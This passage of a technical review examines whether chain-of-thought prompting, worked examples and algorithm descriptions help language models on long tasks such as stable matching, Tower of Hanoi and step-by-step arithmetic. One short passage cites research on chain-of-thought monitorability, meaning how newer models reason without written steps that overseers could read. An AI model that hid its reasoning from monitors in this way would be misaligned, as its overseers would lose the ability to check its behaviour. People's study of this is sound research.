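Jin and colleagues explain the losses with a model in which each reasoning step updates a belief about the answer. The belief starts with some error, and a step changes it as follows:

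new error = (1 − γα) × old error − γ × noise.

Here γ (between 0 and 1) is the weight given to the step's result, and α (between −1 and 1) is how well the step's sub-question targeted the mistake. With γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5, each step removes a quarter of the error. If the sub-question is misleading, with γ = 0.5 and α = −0.5, each step increases the error by a quarter, so a longer chain ends further from the truth.

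From this they derive an ideal length of reasoning, up to which more steps reduce the expected error and beyond which more steps increase it. The increase depends on an additional term for how much the quality of the sub-questions varies. If γ and the average α stay constant, the other terms combined either only fall or only rise as the chain gets longer. The model therefore explains reasonably well how bad sub-questions do damage, but it gives weaker support for a universal turning point.

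Later work has found other cases where reasoning lowers accuracy. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, extended reasoning helped with questions about what a speaker meant but hurt on some trick questions where the first answer was right. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) links long reasoning to failure on questions about what other people believe, and limiting its length reduced the problem.

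Few of these tasks have a known procedure. The letter and game tasks require the model to discover a rule, while sorting and queue problems state the rule or rely on one the model already knows. The closest parallel in a procedural task would be a model that writes a plausible but wrong method and then follows it faithfully.

### How the baseline changes a pooled average

A pooled average mixes experiments with very different baselines. Ariel and colleagues examined 20 published comparisons, and only four prevented the model from reasoning in its direct answer. The others asked for only the answer, showed examples with only answers, or gave no instruction.

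How much difference this makes depends on how often a model reasons unasked. Ariel and colleagues call the share of direct answers that run past 16 tokens w, and propose a simple correction:

gain over requested direct answers ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced direct answers.

The correction assumes that a long "direct" answer is about as accurate as chain of thought, so chain of thought can improve only on the short ones. On competition mathematics, 79% of Qwen4-Max's requested direct answers were long (w = 0.79). Chain of thought gained 16.0 points over forced direct answers, which implies a gain of 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points over requested ones, close to the measured 2.7. The correction worked less well on GSM8K and failed on HotpotQA, where a long answer was often just a long name.

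The wording of the request also affects how often models write long answers. When the prompt didn't mention working, the 29 open models in the study wrote long answers to every GSM8K question. When it forbade working "under any circumstances", they still wrote long answers a third of the time. The survey of reasoning models describes the same behaviour in models told to answer directly, and *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) attributes it to training data full of step-by-step solutions.

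Models were also more likely to reason without being asked on harder questions. For every 10-point increase in difficulty, measured by how often other models got the question wrong, the odds of a long answer rose by about 11%. If the same happens as inputs grow, a loosely worded baseline prompt will produce the most unrequested reasoning at the input sizes where written steps matter most.

### Why short benchmarks say little about long inputs

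Most of the pooled problems are short. GSM8K problems take two to eight steps, far fewer than the 34 at which a model with 98% accuracy per step drops to 50% accuracy overall. A large gain from writing out steps on such problems can therefore be weak evidence about longer inputs.

Kurtulush's data show the start of this pattern. Within a benchmark, accuracy on direct answers fell steadily as questions needed more dependent steps, while accuracy with chain of thought stayed roughly level, so the gain grew with the number of steps. The range of steps was too short to show where the gain would shrink again. Averaging over all the questions would hide how the gain changes with the number of steps.

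### Reasoning models and direct answers in newer models

Sprague and colleagues collected their data before reasoning models were in wide use. In 2024, OpenAI advised users of its first reasoning models that they did not need to tell the models to think step by step. In its 2025 report on the reasoning model R1, DeepSeek recommended prompting the model without worked examples.

Newer models can also do more without writing anything down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reported that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model has lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Some architecture changes had the same effect. The forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and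 cites press reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. Such a model passes text through the same layers several times before it writes a token, so it can do more steps that depend on each other than its number of layers would suggest.

The benchmark results fit this trend. With chain of thought, Kurtulush's three models from 2024 gained 54 to 68 points on GSM8K over direct answers of at most 32 tokens. On a sample of 100 GSM8K questions, Qwen4-Max gained 6.1 points over even shorter forced answers. A model that strong probably solves most grade-school problems without writing steps, so chain of thought can add little. On BIG-Bench Hard, a harder collection of logic and language tasks, the same model gained 16.2 points over forced answers.

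Even small models from 2024 may be able to answer correctly without written reasoning far more often than they do. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) left the prompt alone and changed the model's internal state once, just before it began to write. Over 25 tasks, LLaMA 3.1 8B scored 46% with direct answers, 69% with chain of thought and 85% after this change, which used a tenth as many tokens as chain of thought. Qwen 2.5 7B went from 52% to 86%, against 77% with chain of thought. However, the researchers built a separate change for each question, using internal states already sorted by whether they led to the correct answer. The method therefore cannot answer a new question, but it suggests that a low direct-answer score does not always mean the model needs written steps.

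## Stable matching: explanations, examples and relabelling tested on one algorithm

Stable matching problems can take hundreds of steps to solve, while most problems in the pooled benchmarks take only a few. Their standard solution is also so well known that it probably appears many times in language models' training data. Two studies from 2025 used these problems to test worked examples, requests for reasoning, domain cues and algorithm descriptions.

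### The deferred acceptance algorithm

A matching market has two groups, traditionally men and women, and each person ranks everyone in the other group. A matching pairs each man with one woman and each woman with one man. A blocking pair is a man and a woman who prefer each other to their assigned partners. A matching is stable if it has no blocking pair.

Suppose that three men and three women have these rankings, with the favourite first:

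| Man | His ranking | Woman | Her ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | W1, W2, W3 | W1 | M3, M2, M1 |
| M2 | W1, W2, W3 | W2 | M2, M3, M1 |
| M3 | W2, W1, W3 | W3 | M1, M2, M3 |

Pairing M1 with W1, M2 with W2 and M3 with W3 is not stable. M3 prefers W1 to W3, and W1 prefers M3 to M1, so M3 and W1 form a blocking pair.

In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a procedure that always finds a stable matching, now called the deferred acceptance algorithm. Any man without a partner proposes to the woman he ranks highest among those he has not yet asked. If she is free, she accepts for the time being. If she already has a partner, she keeps whichever man she ranks higher, and the other becomes free. The procedure ends when every man has a partner. On the small market it takes five proposals:

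| Proposal | Response | Pairs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| M1 to W1 | W1 is free and accepts | M1–W1 |
| M2 to W1 | W1 prefers M2 and drops M1 | M2–W1 |
| M3 to W2 | W2 is free and accepts | M2–W1, M3–W2 |
| M1 to W2 | W2 prefers M3 and refuses | M2–W1, M3–W2 |
| M1 to W3 | W3 is free and accepts | M1–W3, M2–W1, M3–W2 |

M1 would rather have W1 or W2, but both prefer their partners to him, so the result is stable. It is also proposer-optimal, meaning each man has the best partner he could have in any stable matching. Pairing M2 with W2 and M3 with W1 would be stable too, and W1 and W2 would prefer it.

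With random rankings and n people on each side, the average number of proposals is at most n × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n). This bound is about 29 proposals for n = 10, 72 for n = 20 and 225 for n = 50. For each proposal, the solver has to find the next name on a man's list and often compare two men on a woman's list.

The problem is easier if all the women rank the men identically. Only one stable matching then exists, and the solver can find it by going down the shared ranking and giving each man his favourite among the women still free, without checking any woman's list again.

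### Seven models on markets of three sizes

Hosseini, Khanna and Singh (2025), in *Matching Markets Meet LLMs*, generated 300 sets of rankings, 100 each for markets with 10, 20 and 50 people a side. Half of the sets at each size were random. In the other half, everyone on one side ranked the other side in the same order.

The study tested two chat models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and five reasoning models. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-70B (a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek R1) were the weaker reasoning models, and o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the stronger ones. A model could retry up to twice if its answer was incomplete or badly formatted, or if it gave someone two partners.

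The baseline prompt already contained a lot of help. It told the model that it was an expert in algorithms, asked for the "proposer-optimal stable matching", and invited the model to explain its thinking in a scratchpad before answering. All the models named deferred acceptance in their replies, although the prompt did not mention it.

A second prompt added a description of the deferred acceptance algorithm in numbered steps. The table shows the percentage of markets for which each model returned a stable matching, first with the baseline prompt and then with the algorithm added. Each score comes from 50 markets.

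| Model | Random, 10 | Random, 20 | Random, 50 | Shared, 10 | Shared, 20 | Shared, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 6 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6 → 10 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 8 → 6 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| DeepSeek-70B | 70 → 74 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 72 → 94 | 14 → 12 | 0 → 0 |
| QwQ-32B | 76 → 84 | 14 → 2 | 0 → 0 | 90 → 88 | 34 → 40 | 0 → 0 |
| o3-mini | 100 → 98 | 68 → 64 | 0 → 0 | 96 → 100 | 80 → 86 | 0 → 0 |
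| DeepSeek R1 | 100 → 96 | 42 → 44 | 0 → 0 | 98 → 100 | 86 → 82 | 54 → 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98 → 100 | 90 → 88 | 8 → 6 | 98 → 98 | 88 → 94 | 40 → 38 |

Market size affected accuracy far more than the prompt did. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 90% of random markets with 20 participants on each side, but 8% of those with 50. If the smaller markets took 72 proposals and the larger ones 225, the 90% score implies about 99.85% accuracy per proposal, and the independent-error formula would predict a score of 72% on the larger markets. The formula predicts 30% for o3-mini, which solved none of them. The likely reason for these shortfalls, as with GPT-4.1's queue scores, is that each step is harder in a larger problem.

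Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 99.7% of 900 questions about single rankings, such as who W5's fourth choice is. At that rate, it would have only about an even chance of answering 225 in a row correctly, and deferred acceptance often needs more than one such lookup per proposal.

Hosseini and colleagues also gave the models an unstable matching to repair, sometimes one with a single blocking pair. Starting close to a solution did not help. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned a stable matching for 61% of these problems, no better than from scratch. With 50 people on each side, repairs often made the matching worse. The share of people in a blocking pair rose from 2% in the starting matchings to 15% after repair by DeepSeek R1, 21% by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% by o3-mini.

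Checking a matching was easier than producing one. The three strongest models correctly judged whether a matching was stable 87% to 92% of the time. The two chat models called most matchings unstable, so they correctly judged roughly 80% of the unstable ones and 20% of the stable ones.

### Adding the algorithm, traces and solved examples

Only one gain from the algorithm description was statistically significant, DeepSeek-70B's rise from 72% to 94% on small markets with shared rankings (p ≈ 0.006). But the table has 42 comparisons, so one result like this could be luck, and the same model gained only 4 points on random markets of the same size.

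In the 13 cells not near the floor or ceiling (baseline scores from 10% to 90%), the average rose from 56.8% to 57.7%. The margin of error on that difference is about 5 points, so this is a much stronger null result than any single cell could give. One of Gemini 2.5 Pro's six baseline scores may be a misprint, since they average 70.3% and the paper reports an average of 68.3%, but correcting it would raise the gain by at most about a point.

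The description added little because the models had already learned the algorithm. They instead had trouble carrying out dozens or hundreds of steps without a mistake.

A worked example might help with that by showing how to keep a record of each step. Hosseini and colleagues tried three kinds on the four weaker models, always with markets of five a side:

- A trace, which lists every proposal and response in one solved market.
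- A shortlist trace, which follows a version of the algorithm in which people also delete names that no longer have a chance. This saves proposals but requires constant updates to the lists.
- Three solved markets with only the final matchings.

The table gives the percentage of stable matchings for the two reasoning models in the group. It leaves out DeepSeek-70B's results on random markets with 20 a side, which were zero with every prompt.

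| Model and market | Baseline | Trace | Shortlist trace | Three solved markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, random, 10 | 76 | 86 | 84 | 90 |
| QwQ-32B, random, 20 | 14 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| QwQ-32B, shared, 10 | 90 | 94 | 92 | 94 |
| QwQ-32B, shared, 20 | 34 | 36 | 34 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-70B, random, 10 | 70 | 60 | 60 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-70B, shared, 10 | 72 | 76 | 68 | 76 |
| DeepSeek-70B, shared, 20 | 14 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

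None of the gains was significant. The two chat models stayed at or below 10% throughout, and none of the four models solved a market with 50 a side under any prompt. On random markets, QwQ-32B did better with every kind of example at 10 a side and worse with every kind at 20. Those differences could be due to chance, but they give no reason to expect a small example to help with a larger problem. The trace contains only seven proposals, about a tenth of the average needed for a random market with 20 a side.

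The shortlist trace was a poor test because the printed example contains mistakes. For instance, after M1 proposes to W4, W1 deletes names from her list when W4 should. The example also omits the last proposals, so two men end up with partners they never proposed to. Low scores with this prompt could come from the faulty example or from the method.

### Training on the same kind of trace

Traces had a much larger effect when the models trained on them. Hosseini and colleagues used a Python program to write 10,000 solved markets, each with the algorithm's steps followed by a trace, and fine-tuned three models on them. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new data and so changes its weights. The percentages of stable matchings, with random and shared rankings combined, were:

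| Model | 10 a side | 20 a side | 50 a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 3 → 55 | 0 → 44 | 0 → 0 |
| DeepSeek-14B | 19 → 51 | 0 → 41 | 0 → 0 |
| QwQ-32B | 83 → 100 | 24 → 100 | 0 → 0 |

After training, QwQ-32B solved every market with 20 participants on each side. With a trace in its prompt instead, it had solved 2% of the random markets and 36% of the shared ones. The model could evidently learn to carry out the algorithm reliably at that size, but one short demonstration was not enough.

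The zeros at 50 a side may come partly from the training setup. The researchers limited each training text to 10,000 tokens. A market with 50 a side has 100 rankings of 50 names, and at two or more tokens a name, the rankings alone would fill that limit. The models may therefore never have seen a complete solution for a market that size.

### Workers and tasks in place of men and women

The researchers also rewrote the problem as one of assigning tasks to workers, left the rest of the market unchanged, and gave it to Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini. This tests a domain cue, since the words "men" and "women" may lead a model to associate the problem with its textbook version, the stable marriage problem.

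The paper's table for this test has o3-mini's rows in the wrong order. As printed, o3-mini solved none of the random markets with 20 a side but 80% of those with 50, which contradicts the main results. If the rows are read as the three random sizes followed by the three shared sizes, the marriage scores match the main results in all cells but one, which differs by 4 points.

Read this way, the change of setting lowered o3-mini's score from 68% to 50% on random markets with 20 a side, and from 80% to 72% on shared ones. With 10 a side, its score fell from 100% to 98% on both kinds, and with 50 a side it scored zero in both settings. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 6% to 8% of the markets with 10 a side in both settings and none of the larger ones, so its results provide almost no evidence about the effect of the labels.

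Hosseini and colleagues found no significant change and took this as further evidence that the models understood the task. The data support a weaker conclusion, because a drop from 68% to 50% with 50 markets per prompt has a margin of error of about 19 points, so the true effect could range from almost nothing to a very large loss. Combining the two sets of markets with 20 a side gives a drop from 74% to 61% for o3-mini, which is at the edge of significance.

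The workers-and-tasks prompt also asked for "a stable matching" without the word "proposer-optimal", which is a cue for deferred acceptance. Any real loss could therefore come from the new labels or the missing word.

### Eight prompts for college admissions

In the college admissions problem, each college can accept several students, up to a fixed capacity, and some students may end up without a place. Fauchard, Carvalho and colleagues built 369 such problems with 5, 10, 15 or 20 students in *Reasoning with Preference Constraints* (2025). They varied the number of places and the length of the students' preference lists, and tested six open models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 70B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 7B, and the reasoning models QwQ-32B and gpt-oss-120b.

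The baseline prompt here gave the model more information than the one in the marriage experiments but less opportunity to write out its reasoning. It told the model to implement the "student-proposing deferred acceptance algorithm (Gale-Shapley)", defined every condition that a correct answer must meet, and told the model to return only the final matching. The step-by-step prompt kept the instruction to return only the matching and put "Think step by step" straight after it, so the two instructions conflicted.

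The strictest measure is the share of answers that gave the student-optimal matching, counting only answers in a readable format. The four chat models never got above 5% with any prompt. The two reasoning models scored:

| What the prompt added | QwQ-32B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | unclear | 79.2% |
| A role as an expert in stable matching | 57.9% | 79.8% |
| One solved example | 53.2% | 79.3% |
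| One solved example with steps | 56.0% | 79.1% |
| "Think step by step" | 60.7% | 78.8% |
| The algorithm in words | 68.7% | 77.8% |
| The algorithm in pseudocode | 60.0% | 79.4% |
| The algorithm in Python | 55.9% | 78.0% |

For gpt-oss-120b, the best and worst prompts were only 2 points apart. QwQ-32B's baseline score is unclear because the paper prints the same figures for the baseline and the role prompt. Those figures fit the number of readable answers under the role prompt but not under the baseline, so the baseline row probably repeats the role prompt's figures by mistake.

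Only describing the algorithm in words produced a sizeable gain. It put QwQ-32B about 11 points ahead of the role prompt, with a margin of error of about 7. The figures in that row are inconsistent, because 72.5% of answers are listed as stable matchings but only 17.7% as respecting the colleges' capacities, which every stable matching must do. Still, the paper's separate results for markets with 5 or 10 students show the same pattern, with 89.5% for the algorithm in words and 80.7% for the baseline.

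It is hard to say why wording helped when pseudocode and Python versions of the same procedure did not. QwQ-32B also gained nothing on average from the numbered steps in the marriage experiments. Tests on other tasks give a better idea of when algorithm descriptions help.

Changing the prompt affected the chat models more on easier measures. Llama 3 8B kept within the colleges' capacities in 21% of its answers with one solved example and in 60% with the Python code. But even with the code, only 1.4% of its answers were stable matchings.

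Fauchard and colleagues credit Mistral 7B with a better grasp of stability than the other chat models, because up to 67% of its answers had no blocking pair when capacities were ignored. A model could score well on that measure by giving every student their first choice. Only 10% to 19% of Mistral's answers respected the capacities, which is what this shortcut would produce.

Fauchard and colleagues suggest that chat models benefit from detailed prompts and reasoning models from general ones. The evidence for this is weak, because the chat models almost never solved the problem, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, did best with a fairly detailed prompt that described the algorithm in words.

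### Repeated feedback

The same researchers tested feedback on the problems with 5 and 10 students, using every model except gpt-oss-120b. After a wrong answer, the prompt listed the conditions the answer had failed and totals such as the number of blocking pairs, but not the pairs themselves. A model had up to five attempts.

With the role prompt, QwQ-32B's share of student-optimal matchings rose from 83.0% on the first attempt to 95.3% on the last, and Llama 70B's rose from 2.3% to 8.2%. Other measures improved and then got worse. When the prompt described the algorithm in words, Llama 3 8B respected the capacities in 66% of its first answers and 47% of its last. Its best attempts did so 76% of the time, so some later answers broke capacities that an earlier one had respected.

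The gains do not show that the models learned from the feedback. A program checked each answer against the correct matching and stopped the process as soon as the model found it, so every extra attempt was another chance to succeed. If QwQ-32B had an 83% chance on every market and every attempt, five attempts without feedback would solve more than 99.9% of the markets. Some markets are harder than others, so the true figure would be lower. The study did not test five fresh attempts for comparison, and the researchers suspect that the improvement comes from producing several different answers.

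### Later models and more realistic rankings

The marriage experiments used models from early 2025 or before, so their zero scores with 50 people on each side are not a limit on current models. Later tests cover newer models but not the full set of prompts. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), Hosseini, Khanna and Wang tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120b on stable matching and related problems. Accuracy still fell quickly as markets grew, even when a solution always existed. When a prompt did not specify what kind of matching to find, the models tended to use the standard algorithm for that type of problem, so knowing the method was again not the main obstacle.

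Feedback in this study was more specific, identifying a blocking pair, and the models had two retries. The problems were also harder, because the rankings contained ties and some markets had no matching that was stable under the stricter definition used. Feedback barely helped with matching markets. The models' usual mistake was to declare that no solution existed, which left no proposed matching to correct.

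Letting the models write and run code improved their results considerably, though they did not write the efficient algorithms that exist for these harder problems. With 10 a side, their programs checked every possible matching. With 50 a side, many ran past the 20-minute limit.

Real rankings are probably neither random nor identical, and how similar they are affects how many proposals a problem takes to solve. Fan, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference to Reciprocity*, simulated a Chinese marriage market with 50 men and 50 women, using a language model to produce their rankings from profiles based on census and survey data. Deferred acceptance needed 873 proposals on average, about four times as many as with random rankings, presumably because many of the men preferred the same women.

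DeepSeek-V4-Pro received the complete rankings and had to produce a matching in a single reply. Over 50 runs, its matchings contained an average of 9.4 blocking pairs, out of 2,450 pairs of people not matched to each other. Fan and colleagues used only one prompt for this test, so it does not show whether an example or an algorithm description would have reduced that number.

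## Experiments that give the model the full procedure

If a model fails on large inputs because it does not know the method, putting the method in the prompt should fix the problem. Describing the algorithm made little difference in stable matching, but the models had evidently already learned it in training. Researchers have also tested prompts that include the method on puzzles that take hundreds or thousands of moves, and on arithmetic procedures that are new to the model.

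### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and N disks of different sizes. The disks start stacked by size on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom, and the solver must move them all to the third peg. Each move takes the top disk from one peg and puts it on another, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one.

The standard solution to the Tower of Hanoi is recursive, meaning it solves the puzzle by solving smaller copies of it. To move N disks, the solver moves the top N − 1 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target, and then moves the N − 1 disks on top of it. The number of moves is therefore T(N) = 2 × T(N − 1) + 1. Since one disk takes one move, this gives T(N) = 2^N − 1, and no shorter solution exists. Three disks take 7 moves, ten take 1,023, and twenty take 1,048,575.

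The puzzle's rules stay the same at every size, and a solver who knows the method can easily find each move. This makes it useful for separating planning from execution, a distinction that *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) also draws. The paper's central claim is that models would still make mistakes over a long task even with a perfect plan. Putting the solution in the prompt tests that claim because the model then only has to carry out the steps.

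### Adding the algorithm to the prompt

The best-known test comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), where Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave four puzzles to reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking mode on, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini. They collected 25 replies per puzzle size. A simulator replayed every move, and one wrong move made the whole answer wrong.

The baseline prompt for Tower of Hanoi already contained the rules, the answer format and a solved example with three disks. With this prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the puzzle with five disks (31 moves). The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek R1 solved 18% of the puzzles with eight disks, and its accuracy collapsed at nine.

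Shojaee and colleagues then added pseudocode for the recursive solution to the prompt and said the model could use it as a scratchpad. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same number of disks. They found this surprising because working out a solution should take much more computation than following one.

The result is good evidence that the models were not failing for want of the algorithm, but a test on Tower of Hanoi can easily miss a smaller benefit. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so even a large improvement in per-step accuracy moves the collapse very little. In the ten-disk puzzle, the first wrong move typically came at around move 100, which implies that the models got roughly 99% of moves right. If a better prompt halved the error rate, the formula for independent errors would give:

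| Disks | Moves | Solved at 99% per move | Solved at 99.5% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 86% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 28% |
| 9 | 511 | 1% | 8% |

Halving the error rate per move shifts the whole accuracy curve by one disk. At seven disks this is a 25-point gain, but with 25 replies per prompt, its margin of error would be about 26 points. The experiment therefore rules out that giving the model the procedure fixes the problem completely, but not that it makes each step usefully more accurate.

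The researchers repeated the test on Checker Jumping, where the number of moves grows more slowly. N red and N blue checkers face each other across one empty space and have to swap sides. A checker can slide forward into the space or jump forward into it over one checker of the other colour, and the shortest solution takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves. Models failed at much shorter solution lengths, some at 24 moves, and pseudocode again didn't meaningfully help.

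However, that pseudocode told the model to go through the board, try every possible move and backtrack from dead ends, using an undefined function called TryMove. A model with this prompt still had to find out which moves lead to the goal. The Checker Jumping result therefore provides little evidence about how models perform when they have the complete solution.

### Did the models run out of room?

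Soon after the Apple paper appeared, Lawsen (2025) argued in the comment *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiment had measured limits on output length rather than on reasoning. Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, wrote most of the comment, and Lawsen removed its name from the author list only because the preprint server does not allow AI authors. Kellogg (2025) quotes a later post in which Lawsen says the comment was meant as satire, but some of its objections were sound.

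Some of the River Crossing puzzles that Shojaee and colleagues used had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, but Shojaee and colleagues counted every attempt as a failure. Their revised paper includes only River Crossing puzzles with up to five pairs. It also drops Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, where the length of the answer might matter.

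The objection about output length was weaker. The first version of the comment assumed that a model had to rewrite the whole list of moves at each step, so the text would grow with the square of the number of moves. A limit of 64,000 tokens would then stop a model at six or seven disks, close to where the collapse occurred. Readers pointed out that models write the list once, and Lawsen corrected the estimate to about 10 tokens per move, which puts the limit at about 12 disks. A solution for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit cannot explain failures at that size.

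Lawsen then argued that the models stop early to avoid writing a long answer, citing replies in which a model gave this reason for stopping. This probably explains some failures. But Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, whereas a model that only stopped early would leave a correct but incomplete list.

In another test, Lawsen asked for a program instead of a list of moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 wrote a Lua function that would print the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. Lawsen reports very high accuracy from replies of under 5,000 tokens, although there were too few trials for a firm estimate. The result shows that the models already knew the algorithm, which explains why adding it to the prompt helped so little. It does not show that they could have listed the moves correctly,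 because writing a program is a different task.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested the effect of output length by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, with each request starting from the position the last one had reached. The model still failed at around eight disks. This method avoids long replies, but solving eight disks still takes 255 correct moves in a row.

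They also tested River Crossing using only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three. With room for four, every crossing is easy to choose, while a boat for three leaves few valid solutions. So a puzzle with a long solution can still be easy if each step is simple enough.

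### One move per request

Models may also fail because they lose track of the disks. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks for Deterministic Games* (2025), Su, Marques and colleagues had a program keep track of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 made each move by calling a tool, which blocked illegal moves and returned the new position. Earlier moves stayed in the prompt.

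The models did worse than when they wrote the whole solution at once, and their accuracy collapsed at fewer disks. They often looped back to positions they had already visited. With eight disks, a model that did so repeated an earlier continuation about 40% of the time.

Su and colleagues take this as a sign that the models follow fixed patterns instead of reasoning. They also suggest that writing the whole solution at once may be easier because a model can draw on solutions it saw in training. That advantage shrinks when the model must choose a move from the middle of a game. The researchers did not repeat their runs, so the exact point of collapse is uncertain. They also used Lawsen's uncorrected estimate of answer length, but no reply reached their 30,000-token limit, so the mistake did not affect the results.

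Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) also had the model make one move at a time, with much more success. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, they solved the 20-disk puzzle, all 1,048,575 moves, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small chat model. Each move used a fresh call with no memory of the other calls. The prompt gave the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position.

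The strategy, for an even number of disks, was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that does not involve it. When the prompt did not supply a strategy, models suggested this one most often.

The system also had two ways of catching mistakes. It threw away any reply that was too long or in the wrong format, since these were more likely to be wrong. Then it collected replies for each move until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If a single reply is right with probability p, and all the wrong replies agree with each other, the right answer wins with probability

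1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k),

where k is the required lead. Suppose p is 99.9%, about the rate that Meyerson and colleagues found for short replies. Without voting, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is practically zero. With k = 3, the chance of choosing a wrong move falls to about one in a billion, and the chance of completing the whole puzzle rises to about 99.9%.

This calculation works only if errors are largely independent, so that a second reply rarely repeats the first one's mistake. In two separate runs on 10,000 random steps, no step went wrong both times. The error rate per move also stayed about the same as the researchers added disks.

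The run shows that a model can carry out a stated strategy almost perfectly for a single move, even deep inside a very large puzzle. This suggests that long answers fail because errors accumulate, and possibly because the text grows. But a conventional program passed the position along, counted the votes and repeated the request, so the model never had to sustain a million steps. The researchers also did not run the same system without the strategy. Without it, a call that received only the position would have to work out how far the solution had progressed, so the strategy may have helped more here than in a single long answer.

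### Steps on which the model is usually wrong

Voting fails when a model repeatedly makes the same mistake. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the optimal strategy for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, then compared one long answer, repeated restarts from the latest position, and one call per move. One call per move generally worked best, but GPT-5.2 did better with restarts on the larger puzzles.

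In Tower of Hanoi, the errors were spread evenly. With up to 12 disks, o4-mini erred no more than 8% of the time on any step, which is low enough for voting to work well. In Checker Jumping, the model got most steps right nearly every time, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. If the model is right 40% of the time on a step, the formula gives the right answer only a 23% chance of winning when the required lead is three votes, and 8% when it is six, so requiring a larger lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

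With one call per move and voting, GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort solved every Checker Jumping puzzle with 14 checkers a side (224 moves), none with 15 (255 moves) and 96% with 16 (288 moves). The hard steps caused this pattern, which a steady error rate could not produce. Which steps were hard also varied by model, so the difficulty seems to come more from the model than from the puzzle.

Pushkin and Abbé had the model look ahead when the votes on a step disagreed. The system asked for the next eight moves from the current position and from the previous one, then voted on the move these longer answers gave for that step. With 13 checkers a side, this raised o4-mini's score from 0% to 76% and GPT-5.2's from 20% to 100%. Writing a few moves ahead seems to give the model a chance to correct a first choice that leads to a dead end.

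All these prompts contained the optimal strategy, yet the models still misapplied it on particular positions. So even a complete and correct description can include steps that are difficult for a given model.

### Arithmetic with every step written out

Puzzles mix several difficulties, since a larger Tower of Hanoi has both more moves and more disks to track. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, used a simpler task in which they could vary the length alone. Each problem gives two numbers, S1 and S2, and a list of calculations. One problem starts with S1 = 8 and S2 = 7:

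| Step | Calculation | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S3 = S1 + S2 | 15 |
| 2 | S4 = S3 − S2 | 8 |
| 3 | S5 = S4 − S2 | 1 |
| 4 | S6 = S4 − S2 | 1 |
| 5 | S7 = S2 + S5 | 8 |

The answer is 8, the value of S7. The prompt leaves out the values in the last column but states every step, so the model does not have to plan.

The procedures had 5 to 95 steps. The researchers separately varied the look-back, which is how far back a step can look for a value it uses. With a look-back of one, each step uses only the previous result and S2, which is always available. With a look-back of seven, a step can use any of the last seven results. They tested 15 open models, from 1.5 billion to about a trillion parameters, on 55,000 problems and scored the first answer in each reply.

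Average accuracy fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95, a slower fall than the independent-error formula predicts. An accuracy of 63% over 5 steps implies about 91% per step, which would leave almost no correct answers at 95. The average combines very different models and operations, and the easier combinations keep it higher at long lengths. Models did about 35 points better on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division, which can produce very large or tiny numbers. Accuracy also fell when every value stayed below 100, from 60% on the shortest procedures to 34% on the longest, so large numbers do not explain the whole decline.

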